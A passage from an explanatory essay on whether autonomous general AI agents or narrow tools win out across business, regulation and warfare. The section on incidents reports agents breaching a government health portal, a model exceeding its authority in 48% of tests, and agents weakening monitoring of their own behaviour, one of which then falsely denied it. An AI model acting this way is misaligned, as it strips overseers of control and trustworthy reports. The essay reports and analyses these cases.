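Company-wide figures also suggest that autonomy helps, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic found that the amount of code each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer, and by the second quarter it was eight times the 2024 level. The timing suggests that autonomy contributed, but the models were also becoming more capable, and more code does not always mean more progress. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review has become the bottleneck. *Q3.5 Timelines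 Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That speedup is large, but much smaller than the increase in code.

The tasks that AI agents can complete are also shorter in ordinary work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths estimated from the tests were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A buyer who used test scores to decide how much autonomy to give an agent would therefore give it too much.

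### Incidents, liability and insurance

Autonomy has also caused trouble for the companies that sell it. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case an agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard about the breach only in September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

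OpenAI responded by trying to make its agents behave better rather than abandoning them. After an earlier incident, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That result doesn't rule out other failures. In October the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own behaviour, and one then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

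Whether such failures put autonomous systems at a competitive disadvantage depends on who pays for the harm. In the earlier example, approval cost 50 cents an action and prevented $5 of harm. But if the harm falls on strangers and the company expects to pay for only 5% of it, approval saves the company 25 cents an action, so it will drop the check even though the check prevents harm worth ten times its cost. Liability changes the decision by making the company pay for more of the harm, and courts have shown some willingness to impose it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

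Companies that risk rare disasters are harder for a market to penalise. Suppose one action in a million causes a loss of $10 million, and approval again catches half of these actions. Approval still prevents an average loss of $5 per action. A company that takes 100,000 actions a year and drops approval saves $50,000 in reviewers' time and has about a 10% chance of a disaster that year. After one year, about nine in ten such companies will have had no disaster and will look better run than rivals that kept approval. Customers and investors who judge by results will mostly reward the companies that dropped it, until one of them suffers a loss large enough to bankrupt it.

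Insurance could make companies pay that cost before a loss occurs. An insurer that charged the expected loss would ask the careless company for $1 million a year and a company that kept approval for $500,000. The extra $500,000 would far exceed the $50,000 saved on reviewers. To set such premiums, insurers would have to estimate the risk and see how closely each customer supervises its agents. However, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Part of the difficulty is that many customers use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Gwern had listed such correlated failures among the things that might slow the adoption of agents, along with regulation and fear of rare disasters, though he thought the pressure towards agents would remain.

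### Laws that would restrict agents

American law could soon make autonomy more expensive, but none of the main proposals had passed by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so an agent's mistakes could cost them more. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The model would be checked once as a whole, so the requirement would not slow down each action.

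The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would prohibit one of the most autonomous uses and leave most others unaffected.

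The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Can people choose tools on purpose?

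Several researchers want governments and developers to favour tools deliberately. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the computing power developers can use for the largest systems and impose the strictest liability on systems with all three properties. Systems lacking one would get lighter treatment, so a broad adviser or a very capable driverless car could still compete, and most of the economic benefits might survive. A reader's comment on *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* makes a similar claim about generality, that safe narrow AI could deliver almost every specific benefit people hope to get from AGI, including longer lives and a stable climate.

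*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a design for a broad AI system without autonomy. This "Scientist AI" would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. Scientists could use it to interpret data and suggest experiments. It could also supervise agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

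The standard objection to having people approve an AI system's actions is that rivals would abandon it. If two companies both approve every action their systems take, either can work up to 16 times faster by stopping. Each then has a reason to stop, even if both would prefer that neither did, and the same applies to countries. Gwern calls a world of tool AIs a highly unstable equilibrium for this reason. Aguirre answers that governments could enforce limits on how much computing power any one system used by tracking the most advanced chips, which come from very few manufacturers. He also argues that no country gains by winning a race to build something it can't control.

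Bengio's AI supervisor would reduce the reward for defecting. If it took one second to check each action, an agent that needed two seconds per action would take 1.5 times as long, compared with 16 times as long with human approval. Unlike a person, the supervisor wouldn't get tired. But it would have to judge harm at least as well as a person, and a capable agent might find harmful actions that the supervisor wrongly approved. Nobody has yet shown that a system without goals can keep up with the best agents when supervising them.

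Restrictions on which tools a model can use, or on what it can do without approval, are hardest to enforce on models that anyone can download. A user can connect such a model to a browser and a bank account and remove every request for approval, and the developer cannot restore them.

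## What have buyers of AI chosen so far?

Airbnb answers many of its guests and hosts with an AI assistant based on Qwen, a family of general models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. The assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another customised version of Qwen summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb chose a general model but uses it in narrow products. It paid Alibaba nothing, so the choice doesn't show up in any AI developer's revenue. Counting models, products or companies can therefore lead to different conclusions about what buyers prefer.

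### Which models do people use?

Most people who choose an AI assistant choose a general one. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Narrow AI such as spam filters may reach more people than either, but few of them chose it or know it is there. The user counts show demand for a general product but not how many different things each person uses it for, since someone who only asks for recipes counts the same as someone who uses the assistant for everything.

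Companies that put models into their own software usually pay by the token. Many buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Over the year to November 2025, about 70% of tokens went to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. The share going to open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, had reached roughly a third by the end of that year. Most of the leading models in both groups are general.

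Using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no model led in every kind of work. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people doing role-play and translation mostly used weaker ones. So buyers match models to jobs, but largely by choosing among general models of different quality and price.

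Price has mattered less to buyers than one might expect. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet Demirer and colleagues put the open models' share of tokens below 30%. Buyers have also spent some of the savings from falling prices on better models. According to a later version of the study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

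Token counts give too much weight to some kinds of work. A coding agent might read and write a million tokens to fix a bug, while translating a letter takes a thousand, so the fix counts as much as a thousand translated letters. OpenRouter's data also leave out ChatGPT use and what large companies buy directly from a developer.

Narrow models have a much larger share when measured by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025. The table shows how downloads of the most popular models were divided among four common kinds.

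| Kind of model | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding and classification | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| Image embedding | 14.8% | 6.6% |
| Text generation | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| Image generation | 27.9% | 23.0% |

Embedding models and classifiers, both narrow systems, together still had more downloads in 2025 than text generators, though the gap had shrunk a lot. An embedding model turns a text or picture into a list of numbers so that software can find similar ones, as a shop's search box does. A classifier sorts things into categories, such as spam and not spam. Both often work alongside a general model. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents may use an embedding model to find the right passages. The median downloaded model had only 406 million parameters, although a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion.

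Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automatic software downloads some models repeatedly without using them, while a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers. Longpre and colleagues removed repeated downloads by the same user on the same day, but filtering download data cannot show how much a company uses a model on its own servers.

Most new retrained versions of open language models are built on Qwen, a family of general models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted versions rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A version needed only six downloads to be counted, so the figure measures which models developers start from, not which of the resulting models people rely on.

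### What runs inside specialised products?

The most successful agents so far are for programming. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was then $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of it. (Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so it can overstate what a fast-changing business will earn.) Claude Code succeeded as a specialist product using a general model with instructions and software tools for programming.

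PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of coding by large companies at 54%. This number appears to come from a survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so it deserves less weight than the revenue figures.

Anysphere, which makes the rival product Cursor, has specialised further by training its own coding models. But when it released Composer 2 in March 2026, it acknowledged that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a general open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere did far more retraining than most companies attempt. The company says about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into Kimi and the rest into further training.

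**Law.** Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, worked with OpenAI on a model trained on American case law. In 2024 OpenAI reported that lawyers preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. By May 2025, Harvey had found that seven newer models did better on its own test of legal work than the system it had first tested less than a year earlier. It began to offer Anthropic's and Google's models as well as OpenAI's. Its product was still designed for legal work, but no longer stood out for having a specialised model.

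In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model for finance from scratch, using 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Within months, researchers reported that GPT-4 did far better than Bloomberg's model on questions that required calculations from company reports. GPT-4 had probably used much more computing, so the comparison didn't test whether specialisation helps when training budgets are equal. But Bloomberg's customers could choose between the two models regardless of what each had cost to train.

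**Customer service** is where large companies most clearly run models they have adapted themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company, were two of three case studies in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that uses across the three companies included customer help, coding and taking inventory. The committee chairmen attribute the trend to low prices, easy customisation and good performance. They want Congress to promote American alternatives, and they picked companies that illustrate their concern. They call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese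 AI, House Says* (2026), so the report can't show how common such adaptation is.

In medicine, patients and hospitals seem to have chosen differently. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Hospitals that want software to read scans mostly buy narrow products, partly because the US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device for a stated use. A general model that read scans just as well would still need authorisation for each use. By 2025 the agency had listed more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, but the list partly reflects what sellers are allowed to offer, and a listed device may have few buyers.

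### Are general agents replacing specialised software firms?

Investors briefly thought general agents would take business from specialist software. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins that let Cowork, its agent for office work, handle legal, sales, marketing and data tasks. Allwork.Space's *Investors Reprice White-Collar Work* (2026) reports that some investors blamed the plug-ins for a wave of selling the following week. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and software, fell 18% in a day, and shares in its competitor RELX fell 14%, according to DIGIT. The legal software company Wolters Kluwer lost 13% and Sage, which makes accounting software, lost 10%.

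The plug-ins only turned a general agent into role-specialised ones. Investors took fright at how cheaply a general AI company could now enter a specialist's market. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) points out that most legal AI products already ran on general models from Anthropic or its rivals, so law firms might save money by buying directly from those companies.

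Within a month, some of the threatened companies had become Anthropic's partners. The Law Gazette reports that Thomson Reuters used Anthropic's software to rebuild its own legal agent, CoCounsel, and that RELX's LexisNexis added Anthropic's legal plug-in to its product. Anthropic also connected Cowork to specialised programs such as DocuSign and Salesforce, so the agent could use them instead of replacing them. Thomson Reuters' shares rose 11% on the news, enough to reverse about half of an 18% fall.

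Later results eased the fear further. *AI Isn't Eating SaaS* (Sirois, 2026) describes August results from Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the largest sellers of business software, that contradicted predictions that AI would take their customers. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) calls the earlier sell-off in software shares a misguided panic. By early October, software shares had reached their highest level of the year and expected earnings had risen sharply, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). At the end of November, investors were more worried about AI companies, and an analyst quoted in *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (MarketWatch, 2026) thought good results from software companies could show that the technology sector has more to offer than AI.

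Share prices reflect what investors expect, so neither the fall nor the recovery shows what customers did. Revenue is better evidence, but it responds slowly because many companies sign software contracts for a year or more, so a customer who decided in February to drop a product may still be paying for it. Salesforce and ServiceNow are large companies that sell many kinds of software, so their results are weak evidence about small firms with one product.

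General-agent makers have meanwhile grown extremely fast. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a slowdown. This growth needn't come at the expense of specialised firms, because Anthropic also sells its models to companies that build their own products. When a law firm pays for CoCounsel, for example, some of the money can go to Anthropic.

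Employers still spend little on agents for office workers who don't program. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported that its large business customers spent less than $75 a month on average for each such user (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that rate, a company with 1,000 of them would pay less than $900,000 a year. That spending might replace a few specialised subscriptions or just add to them. Programming is the one field where makers of general agents have clearly taken a large market, and even there much of the money may be new spending on work that nobody used to pay software to do.

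### Why do buyers mix broad models with narrow products?

Most companies need only part of what a general model can do. In a US Census Bureau survey from late 2025 and early 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. But firms use AI in different functions, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model across many kinds of customer, such as a florist who needs advertisements and an accountant who needs summaries. Selling a general model can therefore benefit the developer even if each customer needs only a few of its abilities.

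A general agent spares a buyer from dealing with many suppliers. Suppose each extra supplier costs a company $30,000 a year in contracts, security checks and connecting software. A specialised product that saves $100,000 a year more than the company's general agent is worth adding, but one that saves only $10,000 more isn't, even though it does the job better. A company that bought the best product for each of ten such small jobs would lose $200,000 a year. Buyers therefore have reason to use specialists for the jobs that matter most to them and the general agent for the rest.

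Volume also matters for companies that retrain a model themselves. If a small customised model saves Airbnb one cent on each of its 250,000 daily summaries, it saves about $912,000 a year, which could pay for several engineers to maintain it. A company with 2,500 summaries a day would save about $9,100 a year and would do better to use a general model without retraining it. This may be why the best-documented cases are large companies with one repetitive, high-volume task.

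Retraining also makes it harder to keep up. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months, and that none of the current top ten had existed ten months earlier. Aubakirova and colleagues see this as a sign that customers can switch easily, which is true for a company that only has to send its requests elsewhere. But DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model in a larger system, and by then the replacement might be out of date too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that old versions stay in use alongside new ones, so some current use reflects choices buyers made long ago.

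Private data protects specialists better than their software does. Anyone with a general model can write instructions for reviewing a contract, but only Thomson Reuters can offer its legal database. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* says the main threat is to the company's software for automating legal work, which had become an important source of growth, rather than to its archives. Even if customers switched to a general agent for their daily work, such a company could still get paid whenever the agent looked something up in its data.

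### How much do companies save by routing?

A company can also send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and the savings from doing so are growing. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that prices per token halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Prices for the leading models show no steady decline, largely because models that reason at length cost far more. Buyers who look only at token prices would miss reductions in the cost of completing a task. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

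Suppose a leading model charges 10 cents for a request and a cheap one charges 1 cent. If 80% of requests are easy, routing those to the cheap model lowers the average cost to 2.8 cents. Cutting the cheap model's price further would save little, because the hard requests account for 2 of those 2.8 cents. As with Ergo, mistakes can cancel the saving. If the cheap model gets an extra 5% of its requests wrong, and each mistake costs $2, that adds 8 cents to the average request, more than the 7.2 cents that routing saves.

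It is unclear how many companies route requests between models. Aubakirova and colleagues describe a growing preference for using several models together, but several of these researchers work at OpenRouter, which makes its money by offering many models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. They were probably trying out alternatives, although a firm that routed many short, easy requests to a cheap model could look the same if use is measured in tokens.

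Some AI products route requests between models without the customer seeing it. In August 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Wired reported in December that OpenAI had removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest plan, after it increased the use of costly reasoning and the slower answers put some people off. Routing saves money only if it sends more requests to the cheaper model than customers would have sent themselves.

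### Does the market fit resource partitioning?

At first glance, the AI market resembles the beer market, where a few large suppliers have most of the demand but many small ones have entered. The number of companies offering models on OpenRouter almost doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, while the number that kept their models closed hardly changed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* reports that five of its 16 open-weight model families received 87.4% of requests.

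But small wineries have higher costs than large ones, whereas most of the new AI companies offer open-weight models, which are cheaper than the leaders' models and often compete with them at general work. Their prices also may not reflect their costs, since the House committees report that leading Chinese developers sell at heavy losses with state support.

The timing is wrong too. Specialists should multiply as concentration rises, but on Hugging Face small developers multiplied from late 2022 to early 2024, while concentration was falling. Their growth would itself reduce concentration, but Longpre and colleagues trace the change to the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that let thousands of people make versions for particular artistic styles. That looks more like new niches forming, which Swaminathan found to be the better explanation for small breweries. Concentration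 began to rise again in 2025. Testing whether specialists then became more likely to survive would require records of AI firms opening and closing, like those for wineries, rather than counts of downloads.

Specialist AI companies also depend far more on their larger competitors than microbreweries do. A microbrewery makes its own beer, but many legal AI companies rent their product's underlying model from a company that has started selling to lawyers itself. That supplier can raise its prices or copy the product, and it can see from its own sales which fields are worth entering. Law firms also have less reason than beer drinkers to prefer a small maker, as long as their contract software works and keeps their clients' secrets.

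Some buyers want control over the model, which makers of closed general agents find hard to provide. Rijo lists changing usage limits and the withdrawal of older models among the reasons a business might hesitate to depend on Anthropic. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running the same version on its own servers for as long as it likes. The desire for control helps open-weight developers, but not narrow models in particular, because a company can download a general model just as easily.

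## What kinds of AI does military competition favour?

An army buys AI much as a company does, but an enemy then tries to make it useless. For example, if radio-controlled drones work well, the other side jams them with radio noise. In Levins's models, conditions changed by chance, whereas an enemy looks for the conditions in which its opponent does worst.

An arms race therefore makes a system's worst score matter rather than its average. The earlier specialists averaged 0.6 when A and B were equally common, but an enemy that can bring about B whenever it meets A-specialists reduces their score to 0.2. Against that enemy, a generalist that scores 0.5 in both conditions beats either kind of specialist alone. As with bet-hedging, a force split equally between the two kinds of specialist does better than the generalist. War thus favours breadth in the army as a whole, but if the trade-off is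 strong, a mixture of narrow systems is a better way to achieve it.

An army can also redesign its specialist systems after the enemy has countered them. Suppose they score 1.0 until the enemy finds a countermeasure, then 0.2 until a new design returns the score to 1.0. The table shows their average score.

| Time until the enemy counters a design | Redesign takes 2 weeks | Redesign takes 6 weeks | Redesign takes a year |
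|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 12 weeks | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 1 year | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

A generalist that always scores 0.7 beats the specialists in every row if a redesign takes a year, but loses to them in every row if a redesign takes two weeks. This assumes the enemy never finds a countermeasure to the generalist.

In Ukraine, new countermeasures can make even the best drones obsolete within a few weeks, according to an analyst quoted by Army Technology. The Australian Army Research Centre regards the ability to design, adapt and counter such systems quickly as a core part of battlefield effectiveness. Each side also copies what works for the other, which shortens any lead. These conditions favour cheap narrow systems, if factories can keep up with the changes.

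Peacetime buying favours breadth, because a design that will serve for decades has to work in wars nobody can foresee. *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), by the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, describes American procurement as built for complex programmes with long cycles. Breadth can be expensive. The research organisation RAND concluded in 2013 that the F-35, one fighter design in three versions for three services, would probably cost more over its lifetime than three separate fighters. Each service's requirements had complicated the design for the others. RAND did not compare performance in combat.

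Failure is also more serious in war, but mainly for the army as a whole. A lost war can end an army, as a score of zero ends a lineage, so the army needs some protection against every likely condition. A lost drone costs a few hundred dollars and is easily replaced. Losing a crewed aircraft is much worse. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An army can therefore risk using narrow machines that often fail, as long as nobody is on board and they don't all fail in the same way.

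### Why drones in Ukraine became partly autonomous

By 2025, drones were attacking 80–85% of targets on Ukraine's front line, and Ukraine could build 10 million a year, the KSE Institute reports. Most needed a radio link to a pilot. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, describes how jamming led to the spread of terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight even if the pilot loses contact. Short-range drones got it on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

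Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely piloted ones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). AI-guided drones had made up only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, but she thought the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share.

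Guidance is also cheap. One Ukrainian company's module reportedly costs about $50. If a $500 drone hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $50 module that triples the hit rate to 60% would cut the cost per hit to about $917 and the flights per hit from five to about 1.7. Even a $1,000 module would break even at that hit rate. Fewer flights would also save crew time, as CSIS estimates that one short-range drone strike occupies three to six people.

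These hit rates may be inflated, since manufacturers and military units both have reasons to report success. The advantage is also presumably smaller where nobody is jamming the pilot's signal. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

Autonomy was only one answer to jamming. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the pilot keeps control without a radio signal. The *Unmanned Tech Brief* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that nobody has found an effective countermeasure, although Army Technology reports that these drones may miss up to 80% of the time. Jamming therefore favoured drones that don't depend on radio, some of which are no more autonomous than earlier drones.

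Terminal guidance is a narrow form of autonomy in which a person usually chooses the target and software takes over part of the flying. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI in Ukraine as still mainly human-in-the-loop, and finds that most of the AI's value comes from modules that work with other systems. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. But later in the same paper, it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The evidence for full autonomy is therefore much weaker than for terminal guidance.

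### Narrow machines and broad software

Limited onboard computing also keeps drones narrow. A general model with 500 billion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. A small computer with 8 gigabytes could hold about a sixtieth of that, and would need some of its memory for other work. A drone could instead consult a large model in a data centre, but only over the kind of link that the enemy is trying to cut. Better chips and smaller models will loosen this limit. The economic limit will last longer, because any extra ability on a single-use drone has to justify its cost in one flight.

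The software that connects the machines has a wider range of functions than the machines themselves. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, and CSIS argues that they would be unmanageable without a program called Delta. Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources, shows who is where and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers, and developers added functions as units asked for them. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

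Delta and the drones resemble an ensemble, but people still make most of the assignments, so Delta is not yet a full orchestrator. Its success shows that an army can do a wide range of tasks with narrow machines if coordinating them takes little effort. Nobody has a force of general-purpose robots, so we can't yet tell which approach works better.

The United States has had more trouble with coordination. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, a program for intelligence and targeting, the basis of its plan to connect all the services. A CSIS paper reports that each service is still building its own system beside Maven or on top of it, and that drone manufacturers add their own control programs. The paper argues for one government-owned layer that works with any manufacturer's drones. It advocates faster adoption of autonomy, but Dan Driscoll, the Army's civilian head, has also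 complained about the fragmentation it describes. He told senators that Delta, by contrast, connects every drone and sensor in a single network.

American spending is moving towards cheap uncrewed systems. The Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because procurement was falling behind the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Its organisers aim to have it working by October 2027, and its mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

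The cost exchange compares what each side spends. A defender that fires a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker, even if the missile hits. CSIS counts about 5,300 long-range attack drones and 222 missiles in Russia's strikes on Ukrainian cities in October 2025. Such cost differences favour cheap machines on both sides, including cheap interceptors, but they favour autonomy only where it lowers the cost of each success.

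### General models for planning and staff work

A headquarters has different needs from a drone. Its staff read reports, compare plans, write orders and manage supplies, often within one job, so the work is fine-grained in ecological terms. A headquarters can also use large computers, and its staff can check many of an AI's answers before anyone acts on them.

These conditions favour general models, and the Pentagon has chosen them. In his January AI strategy for the Department of War, the government's current name for the Defense Department, Hegseth (2026) aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models through a platform called GenAI.mil. He requires new models to be available within 30 days of their public release. Another project develops agents for managing battles and supporting decisions. Annett and Giordano (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence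 and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon planned to use commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

Anthropic's Claude was already in wide use. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the company's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its military uses. National security customers had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. The military later confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

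China's armed forces seem to want something similar. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to them had adapted Llama, Meta's general open-weight model, for military intelligence. In October 2025 it reported that DeepSeek, another general model, had appeared in a dozen military tenders that year. Researchers at a Chinese university said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. But a tender is evidence of what an army wants rather than what it uses, and speed in a simulation is weak evidence of the quality of the plans.

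The American evidence is also more about adoption than results. Hegseth ordered his staff to base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. That data could eventually show whether general models help. But an order to use AI everywhere will itself increase use, so usage figures could make a mediocre system look successful.

Military buyers also want to be able to replace any model. Hegseth's strategy requires "modular" systems in which another company can replace a component with a better one. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. An army can therefore prefer general models and still refuse to depend on a single one.

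### The dispute over Claude

Hegseth's strategy also called for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and it refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two different laws.

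The courts have disagreed about these designations. In August a federal judge in California set one aside, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covers both rulings). Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court is likely to grant the request.

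The case for the Pentagon is that an army can't plan around a supplier's private veto. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline military business, but can't expect to become part of military systems and still control their lawful use. The California judge found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used Claude. The appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old versions indefinitely (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

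The dispute was about who controls a model, and neither side objected to its breadth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and by August the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Hegseth also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The dissenting appeals judge warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree or risk a designation. If so, military buying will favour suppliers that impose fewer limits, much as Hendrycks predicted. But this pressure came from an official through a contract, not from a military defeat caused by a supplier's limits.

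### Will speed force commanders to hand over decisions?

Many people expect war to remove humans from decisions because the side that waits for a human to decide will lose. Hegseth's strategy states that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October that AI was crowding out human judgement and shortening the time between finding and striking targets (Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026)).

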